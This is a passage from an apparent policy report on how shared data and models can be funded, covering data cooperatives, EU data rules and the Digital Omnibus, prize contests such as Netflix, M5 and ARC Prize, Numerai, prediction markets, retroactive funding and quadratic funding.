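MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, has existed since 2015. Its entry in onlineinfo.ch's company register, *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, listed it as active in June 2026. Anyone can open an account, store personal data there and allow selected studies to use it. Account holders may also join the cooperative.

GPAI's report describes three steps for each request: an ethics board reviews it, the members vote on it by simple majority at a general assembly, and each person then decides whether to share their own data. A newspaper article by Zoë Hitzig, quoted on the cooperative's website (MIDATA, *My Data*), describes a lighter system: the assembly governs policy and an elected ethics board reviews the requests. Members can withdraw their data at any time.

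MIDATA charged new members a one-time fee of CHF 40, and in 2021 it seemed to get most of its money from grants and other outside funding. A joining fee this small cannot sustain such an organisation. If one software developer costs CHF 120,000 a year, MIDATA would need 3,000 new members a year to pay for that developer alone. ETH Zurich and the Bern University of Applied Sciences helped by developing its software.

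MIDATA compares itself to blood donation and says cooperatives like it "work best without financial incentives". This fits experiments in which small payments weakened people's own motives. But account holders also get useful health apps, so MIDATA's survival does not show that goodwill alone is enough to sustain it.

Driver's Seat, a cooperative founded in Colorado in 2019, had an app through which drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft shared their work data. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Using Data to Boost Incomes and Agency* explains that the app showed them which services and trips paid best. The cooperative also sold combined data on journeys to cities and transport agencies. Drivers held at least 51% of the seats on the board that approved these sales, and members were entitled to at least 51% of the profits. An individual could not veto a sale but could withdraw consent and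 ask for their data to be deleted.

Thousands of drivers had contributed data to Driver's Seat by 2021, according to Bietti and colleagues. In March 2024, the Platform Co-op Directory listed only ten members. It gave the cooperative's stage as "reflection and introspection", listed finding funding among its challenges, and described its platform in the past tense. The cooperative had probably stopped offering its app, although the entry does not record a closure. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the decline, because many drivers who shared data may never have become members.

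In 2021, Driver's Seat earned revenue only from sales to public authorities, though the Rockefeller Foundation also supported it. The cooperative offered drivers a practical tool and a share of the profits. If it still struggled for money, a cooperative that collects opinions about acceptable risks would probably struggle more, because its members would get no such tool and its only customer might be a planner that used their answers.

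Open Humans, an American non-profit for sharing personal and health data, does not try to earn anything from the sharing. Three foundations funded it. Members approve each use of their own data, and any member can help review proposed projects. Open Humans had 12,364 members in September 2021, six years after it started.

### The EU's rules for donated data

The EU tried to make people trust such organisations by regulating them. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, created the official category of data altruism organisation, a non-profit that collects donated data for purposes such as medical research. Donors may receive compensation only for the cost of making their data available, so the scheme depends on people who already want to give.

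The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), sets out what an organisation must do to join the EU's public register:

- remain non-profit and free from commercial influence in its work with donated data;
- report openly on its aims, activities, funding and handling of data;
- obtain explicit and specific consent, which donors can withdraw;
- follow a rulebook on security, information for donors and technical standards, which the European Commission was supposed to write.

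Registration is voluntary. A registered organisation may use an official label and logo but gets no funding. By May 2025, some 20 months after the rules took effect, only one organisation had registered.

In July 2026, datos.gob.es described the Barcelona non-profit DATALOG as one of the pioneers on the register. People and organisations can give DATALOG data about city life for research on subjects such as energy poverty and transport. Researchers can experiment with artificial or anonymised data, or work with real data on a protected server from which they cannot take copies. A shared world model could use the same method for a power station's records. The datos.gob.es portal still described the rulebook as forthcoming.

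### The rules for data intermediaries

The Data Governance Act also covers data intermediaries, which connect people or companies that hold data with those who want to use it. Intermediaries may charge fees, but they must register and remain neutral. They cannot use the data for their own purposes or for advertising profiles, and they must run the service through a separate legal entity. They may offer extras such as anonymisation only if the data holder requests or agrees to them. In July 2026, the register included two Spanish organisations, one that passes on people's employment, tax and debt records for use by financial companies, and one for health and economic data.

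The Commission later found that these rules had left intermediaries without a workable financial model. An ordinary technology company can offer data sharing cheaply and make money by analysing the data or selling related services. A neutral intermediary can earn little beyond a fee for connecting the parties. Driver's Seat earned all its revenue by selling combined data and its own analysis, a model that would not fit easily with the European rules.

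Under the act, data cooperatives are intermediaries that should help members understand and negotiate the terms on which they share data. platform.coop's *Legislating on Data Commons* calls the legal support cooperatives can give their members "procedural at best". A cooperative can explain a contract to its members, but the act gives it no stronger claim on a company that wants their data.

### The Digital Omnibus

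In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would move what remains of the Data Governance Act into the Data Act, which gives users access to data from connected products. Intermediaries would no longer have to register, and those that did could run their service in the same company as their other business, as long as they kept it separate. The package would also drop the rulebook for data altruism organisations.

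National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that talks there have paused because of disagreements within the largest group, the centre-right EPP. The existing law applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

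Critics object less to the lighter rules for intermediaries than to other parts of the package. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the governments' position would make data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection, and open personal data to AI training. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, finds that a few provisions in the Commission's proposal simplify the law, but more would work against the proposal's stated aims. He assumes that people and businesses take part in a market to the extent that they can rely on its rules. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek open technology organisation, has campaigned over the articles on open licences and exclusive agreements and welcomed amendments that members of the Parliament tabled over the summer (*Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες*, 2026).

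Weaker data rights would be a particular problem for data trusts, because a trustee can only exercise rights that members have. The Commission's proposal would let companies refuse some requests from people who want to see their data for reasons other than data protection. Worker Info Exchange uses such requests to collect workers' data and defend their interests at work. Powar and colleagues note that its founders had earlier used this approach in a case against Uber, which they won in the UK Supreme Court.

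### Demand, rules or money

Many people who study or regulate data are interested in these organisations. *Data protection beyond data rights* finds demand for collective control of data in many jurisdictions and across otherwise opposed political positions, but some experts in GPAI's survey suspected that most of the demand for data trusts came from experts like themselves. The general public has shown less interest. People will often let a body they trust use their data, but few will look for one and sign up. Open Humans gained about 2,000 members a year, and most of the survey panel members who agreed to donate their social media data never did so.

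The EU register of data altruism organisations is nearly empty, probably because organisations gain little from the label. Drug companies began registering their trials because medical journals refused to publish unregistered ones, but a European charity loses almost nothing by staying off the register. Heavy rules are a weaker explanation, since nobody has to register to collect donated data and the Commission never adopted the rulebook that was to contain the most detailed requirements.

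For intermediaries, the rules are a more plausible cause, because they are compulsory and restrict what an intermediary can sell. But GPAI's survey found small projects relying on grants two years before the rules took effect, and Driver's Seat had trouble finding funding in the United States, where the rules never applied. Bietti and colleagues warned in 2021 that grants alone were unlikely to cover a cooperative's software and marketing. Outside investment would help, but it could weaken the members' control, which is the reason for having a cooperative.

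Lack of funding is therefore the best explanation for why these organisations stay small, and weak demand is part of the reason they lack it. Members benefit too little to pay much in fees, and few customers have wanted the data enough to cover the costs. The European rules probably made this worse for intermediaries. The Omnibus may help some of them, but it would not give anyone a new reason to donate data. A trust set up to look after a shared preference model would need permanent public or charitable funding for its trustee and staff, and its organiser would still have to recruit contributors by other means.

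## Prizes, tournaments and matched funding

A sponsor who offers a prize pays nobody until somebody delivers a result, whereas a data trust has to pay its trustee and staff every year, whether or not anyone contributes.

### When a prize beats a grant or a wage

A prize works best when the sponsor can test a result but doesn't know who can produce it. Suppose a public body wants a model that predicts breakdowns at power stations, and has ten years of unreleased breakdown records. To award a grant or hire someone, it would have to judge applicants by their reputations and promises. With a prize, it can let anyone enter, test every model on those records and pay whoever predicts best, even a retired engineer who would never have won a grant.

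The sponsor must also know roughly what the result is worth. Williams's *Innovation inducement prizes* reviews the economic research on this question, including a 1983 paper by Brian Wright. Wright found that if the sponsor and the researchers both know a project's costs and benefits, a prize or contract is usually better than a patent, because a patent holder charges prices that shut some users out. If only the researchers know them, a patent may be better, because it gives companies their own reason to drop projects of little value.

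Success is also hard to specify in advance. In 1994, the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1m for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that was 99% accurate, cost less than 25 cents and needed no more than two hours' training. Nobody claimed the money. American electricity companies offered $30m in 1992 for an efficient refrigerator, but made most of the payment depend on sales. Whirlpool met the technical requirements but sold too few refrigerators to receive the prize. The sponsor of a world model could likewise hold back part of a prize until planners had used the winning entry.

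Grants suit research whose aim nobody can state in advance. They also cover costs as they arise, whereas a scientist who enters a prize contest needs other funding until the contest ends.

### What a contest costs its entrants

Suppose the prize is £100,000, entering costs £5,000 and each entrant has an independent 10% chance of solving the problem. If several succeed, each is equally likely to win. With n entrants, each can expect to receive

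£100,000 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/n.

That is £5,092 with 16 entrants and £4,901 with 17, so 16 people enter. Together they spend £80,000 for an 81% chance that at least one succeeds. Some duplication is useful when nobody knows which approach will work, but the sixteenth entrant raises the chance of success by only two percentage points. That person's £5,000 is well spent only if a solution is worth more than about £243,000.

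At least 15 of the 16 entrants get nothing for their work, and people who can't afford to lose £5,000 don't enter. Entrants also have a reason to keep promising ideas secret until the deadline. Scientists already worry about being beaten to a discovery, and with a prize they could lose the prize money as well.

It is harder to establish whether prizes produce results that would not otherwise have appeared. Rethink Priorities found little quantitative evidence of their effect on innovation. Prizes did attract many more competitors to English agricultural shows between 1839 and 1939, and medals had more effect than money.

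### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, the film rental company Netflix offered $1m to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 customers and withheld others to test the predictions. More than 5,000 teams submitted predictions over the next three years.

Netflix reduced secrecy by awarding $50,000 progress prizes and requiring the winners to publish their methods. Teams borrowed from one another's papers and eventually merged. The winning team, a merger of three teams, achieved a 10.06% improvement in 2009. A rival team did equally well on the hidden test but received nothing because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

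The public got detailed descriptions of the methods, which influenced later research on recommendation systems. The Netflix contest had rewarded only accuracy, unlike the refrigerator prize. Netflix used two methods from the first progress prize but not the full winning system, because it thought the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

A more serious problem was that the data did not keep customers anonymous. Netflix had replaced their names with numbers, but Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that eight of a customer's ratings, even if two were wrong, and their dates to within two weeks were enough to single out 99% of the records. They also matched some records to public film reviews. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in March 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the US Federal Trade Commission.

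### The M5 forecasting competition

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised competitions since 1982 to find out which methods predict best. In the fifth, M5, held in 2020, entrants forecast 28 days of sales at the American retailer Walmart. The contest for the most accurate forecasts offered $50,000 in prizes, about $9 for each of the 5,507 teams that entered.

YeonJun In, a student in South Korea, won with forecasts 22.4% more accurate than those of the organisers' best benchmark method. Walmart would have been unlikely to give an unknown student a research contract, so the result is a good example of what open entry can do. But only 7.5% of teams beat that benchmark, and the others added little to the forecasts, though they may have learned something.

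The organisers published the data and the leading methods. Prizes may therefore suit the parts of a shared world model that cover recurring quantities, such as daily electricity demand, because a sponsor can soon collect new outcomes to test against.

### ARC Prize 2026

ARC Prize runs contests based on visual puzzles and games that test whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar rules. For 2026 it offered $2m in total and required entrants to publish their work under a permissive licence before they received official scores on the private test. Netflix had paid winners to publish, but ARC's rule also gives the public some of the losing methods.

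The ARC Prize contest drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026), up from 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries the previous year (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The top score on the puzzles rose from 24% to 91.25%. ARC Prize paid out nearly $1m, or about $118 per team, but Yi-Chia Chen alone won roughly $450,000. The first prize for the puzzles was $425,000, conditional on publication (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*).

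The organisers also awarded prizes partway through the games contest. ARC Prize (2026) published the three leading entries from June and invited other teams to copy them. Tufa Labs, which came first in June, still won the final contest after its entry was published.

It is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the prize. Tufa Labs attributed its June gains to better underlying models and their ability to interpret images, and those models would have improved without the prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that started from the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and combined it with many other techniques. Frieder concluded that no single component explained the result. A prize pays whoever assembles the winning entry, and the makers of the free model it uses may get nothing.

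The largest award also went unclaimed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100% on the games. The best entry scored 72.56%. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with special software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Closed models were ineligible because entries had to run without internet access and use only openly licensed components. OpenAI would be very unlikely to release its leading model for $700,000. A prize can get individuals and small teams to publish, but a company will refuse if its secret is worth more than the prize.

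### Numerai

A prize pays for a model once, but a model of electricity demand goes out of date. The American hedge fund Numerai pays for new predictions in every round of its tournament. It gives contributors disguised stock market data, and they train models on their own computers and send back one number per stock. Numerai combines the predictions into its Meta Model, which it uses to trade.

Contributors earn money only if they stake NMR, Numerai's token, on their predictions. Numerai's *Staking* gives the formula for rounds in the main tournament since 6 November 2026:

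return on stake = 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC,

limited to between −100% and +200%. NCORR measures how closely the predictions matched the stocks' performance over 60 days, and NMMC measures how much they added to the Meta Model. A contributor who stakes 10 NMR and scores 0.01 and 0.005 earns a return of 0.08 + 0.16 = 24%, and gets back 12.4 NMR. With scores of −0.01 and −0.005, the contributor would lose 2.4 NMR. Numerai destroys lost tokens, so it does not profit from contributors' losses.

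The large weight on NMMC discourages contributors from submitting what others already know, which is also the purpose of Hanson's market scoring rule. Only predictions with a stake influence the Meta Model, so it draws mainly on people who are confident enough to risk something. But influence also grows with the size of the stake, so someone with an excellent model and little money can have less influence than a rich contributor.

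The limits can let someone profit from stakes that don't reflect real confidence in a model. Suppose someone stakes equally on two models with opposite predictions, and their scores are equal and opposite. The gains and losses usually cancel out. But in an extreme round with returns of 150% and −150%, one stake gains 150% and the other loses only 100%, so the staker profits even though the pair has added nothing to the Meta Model.

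Numerai can afford to keep this going because it uses the results to trade. Numerai (2026) reported that it managed about $700m and that contributors had staked more than 1.1 million NMR. It pays them from a reserve that had shrunk to 3.1 million NMR, out of a maximum supply of 11 million. It also spent $3.2m in under a year buying tokens back. Contributors take a further risk because the value of their reward depends on the token's price.

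The public gets very little from Numerai. According to its *FAQ*, contributors normally keep their code and models private, and Numerai does not publish its combined model for stocks, the Meta Model. It does give participants the combined model for cryptocurrencies, which its fund doesn't trade. A public body could pay for forecasts of electricity demand in the same way and publish the combined forecast, but it would still not receive the contributors' models.

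### Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known prediction markets, a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% can buy at 60 cents and expect to gain 10 cents before fees. The money comes mainly from other traders, so the markets are busiest on subjects that many people want to bet on. Sport made up most of Kalshi's trading in 2025. Few people would bet on whether a particular electrical transformer will fail, and the best-informed trader might be an employee who could cause the failure.

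Long-term questions also tie up traders' money. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, which helps, but a planner may need forecasts of events decades away.

A trader in a prediction market reveals a price but not the model behind it. If the market price implies a 12% chance of a blackout, a planner can't tell from it how a second cable would change that chance. Someone could open a new market on the effect of the cable but, as with Hanson's rule, it could pay traders by results only if the cable were built.

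Tournament organizers can also require entrants to explain their methods. Metaculus, a forecasting site that offered $30,000 a quarter for forecasts by AI programs in 2024–25, still awards prizes for them. To be eligible, entrants had to complete a survey about how their program worked, according to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* (2026). Others can learn from such a survey which approaches work, but not enough to run the program. Metaculus also arranges free credits for AI models, which reduces what entrants have to spend before they know whether they will win.

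Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* describes a contest, held from September to November 2026, in which entrants submitted the models themselves, as code that predicted whether an AI system had answered a test question correctly. The organisers ran the code on unpublished answers and scored it with the Brier score, a quadratic scoring rule. The ten best teams had to publish their code to appear in the final ranking. The organisers offered every team authorship of a joint paper and let the leading teams present their work. Similar rewards attracted teams to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, but here the leading models also become public.

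### Payment after the fact

Prizes still require a sponsor to know what to ask for. Retroactive funding avoids this by letting people build whatever they think will be useful, then paying for the work that proved useful. Supporters argue that it is easier to agree on which work has been useful than on which work will be.

Optimism, a network that makes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain cheaper, has tried this on the largest scale. In its first round, in late 2021, it gave $1m to 58 projects. In its third, which ended in January 2024, it split 30 million of its tokens, then worth roughly $100m, among 501 projects. The recipients included people who maintained software, wrote guides and taught newcomers, work that a prize for the best prediction would not have rewarded.

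Judging that work was difficult because fewer than 150 voters had to consider more than 600 applications in the third round. At ten minutes each, reading them all would have taken a voter over 100 hours. A project needed votes from at least 17 people to receive anything, and its payment depended on the median amount they proposed. The minimum favoured projects that voters already knew of.

In the fourth round, voters instead chose which measures of use should count, such as users and transactions, and a formula divided 10 million tokens among 207 projects. Voters had less to read, but projects had a reason to inflate the measures. A count of how often planners consulted a power station model would have the same weakness if the model's maker could generate queries automatically.

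Contributors bear even more risk than in a contest, because they don't know what voters will reward. Someone who spends 10 on a model and sees a one-in-four chance of being paid needs to expect at least 40 if they are paid, or they will lose money on average.

### Quadratic funding

With matched funding, a sponsor adds money to other people's gifts, so the public helps to decide which projects to support. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a formula for the total that a project receives from n gifts c₁ to cₙ:

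F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives 100² = $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project receives (√100)² = $100 and the sponsor adds nothing.

The formula is meant to overcome free riding. If S is the sum of the square roots of the contributions, an extra dollar from contributor i, who has given cᵢ, raises total funding by S/√cᵢ dollars. The contributor therefore keeps giving until an extra dollar of funding is worth √cᵢ/S dollars to them. These fractions add up to 1 across all contributors, so the last dollar of funding is worth a dollar to the group, which is where funding should stop.

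The sponsor pays for nearly all of this. To fund the model that cost 10, each of the 1,000 laboratories would need to give only 0.00001, because (1,000 × √0.00001)² = 10. Their gifts would total 0.01, and the sponsor would supply the other 9.99. So in practice, quadratic funding is mostly a way for a sponsor to learn which public goods people value.

Quadratic funding soon exhausts sponsors' money. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, studied Gitcoin, a platform that has used the formula since 2019, mainly to support open-source software. In the first round, 132 people gave $13,242 to 26 projects, and sponsors added $25,000. Pasquini found that contributors tended to spread small gifts across many projects, and that the matching money ran out early in the rounds. When funds are short, a platform can reduce every match by the same proportion, but an extra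 gift then brings in less matching money and the argument that the formula is efficient no longer holds. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) analyses a version that distributes only the sponsor's pool, in which a project may receive less than people committed to it.

False identities are very profitable under this formula. One person who splits a gift of C equally among k names brings the project

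(k × √(C/k))² = kC.

A project's owner could therefore give it $1 under each of 100 names and collect $10,000. Real people can do something similar by funding one another's projects. If ten project owners each give $1 to each of the other nine, each spends $9 and receives $81 (9²). Pasquini found a significant amount of reciprocal giving on Gitcoin. This may have been strategic, but programmers who use each other's software also have an honest reason to support it.

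Gitcoin has responded by checking contributors' identities and by reducing the match for people who tend to support the same projects. Identity checks cannot stop ten real owners from colluding. The reduced match makes collusion less profitable but can penalise a genuine community, such as ecologists who all support the same few wetland models.

### What a sponsor could buy

Sponsors could use prizes to pay for the parts of a shared world model whose predictions they can soon test, such as those about electricity demand, traffic or the ordinary wear of common equipment. They would need to require code and publication, as ARC Prize and Stanford do, to get a usable model rather than just a forecast. They could also pay for proofs that a model has a stated property, because software can check them. Retroactive or matched funding would suit the tools, general models and maintenance that many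 people rely on but nobody can rank by accuracy.

Models of rare disasters, or of plans that nobody carries out, would be much harder to buy because there are few outcomes to test them against. A sponsor would also struggle to judge a model of a private power station if only the owner had the station's records.

Prizes are poorly suited to collecting stated preferences because there is no best entry. If one resident would accept a power line and another wouldn't, neither answer is better, and a planner needs both. A prize draw might persuade more people to reply, but it would reward careless replies as much as considered ones.

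A sponsor could instead offer a prize for predicting people's choices, as Netflix did, and test the entries on choices it had kept secret. This might produce a good reward model. But entrants would need to train on records of many people's choices, and exposing opinions about risk, religion or politics would be more damaging than exposing film ratings. Correctly predicting that someone would accept a risk also doesn't mean they have agreed to it.

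Gifts under quadratic funding express preferences that people back with their own money. But a person who can afford to give $100 adds ten times as much to the sum of square roots as someone who gives $1, and the basic formula does not count residents' objections to a project.
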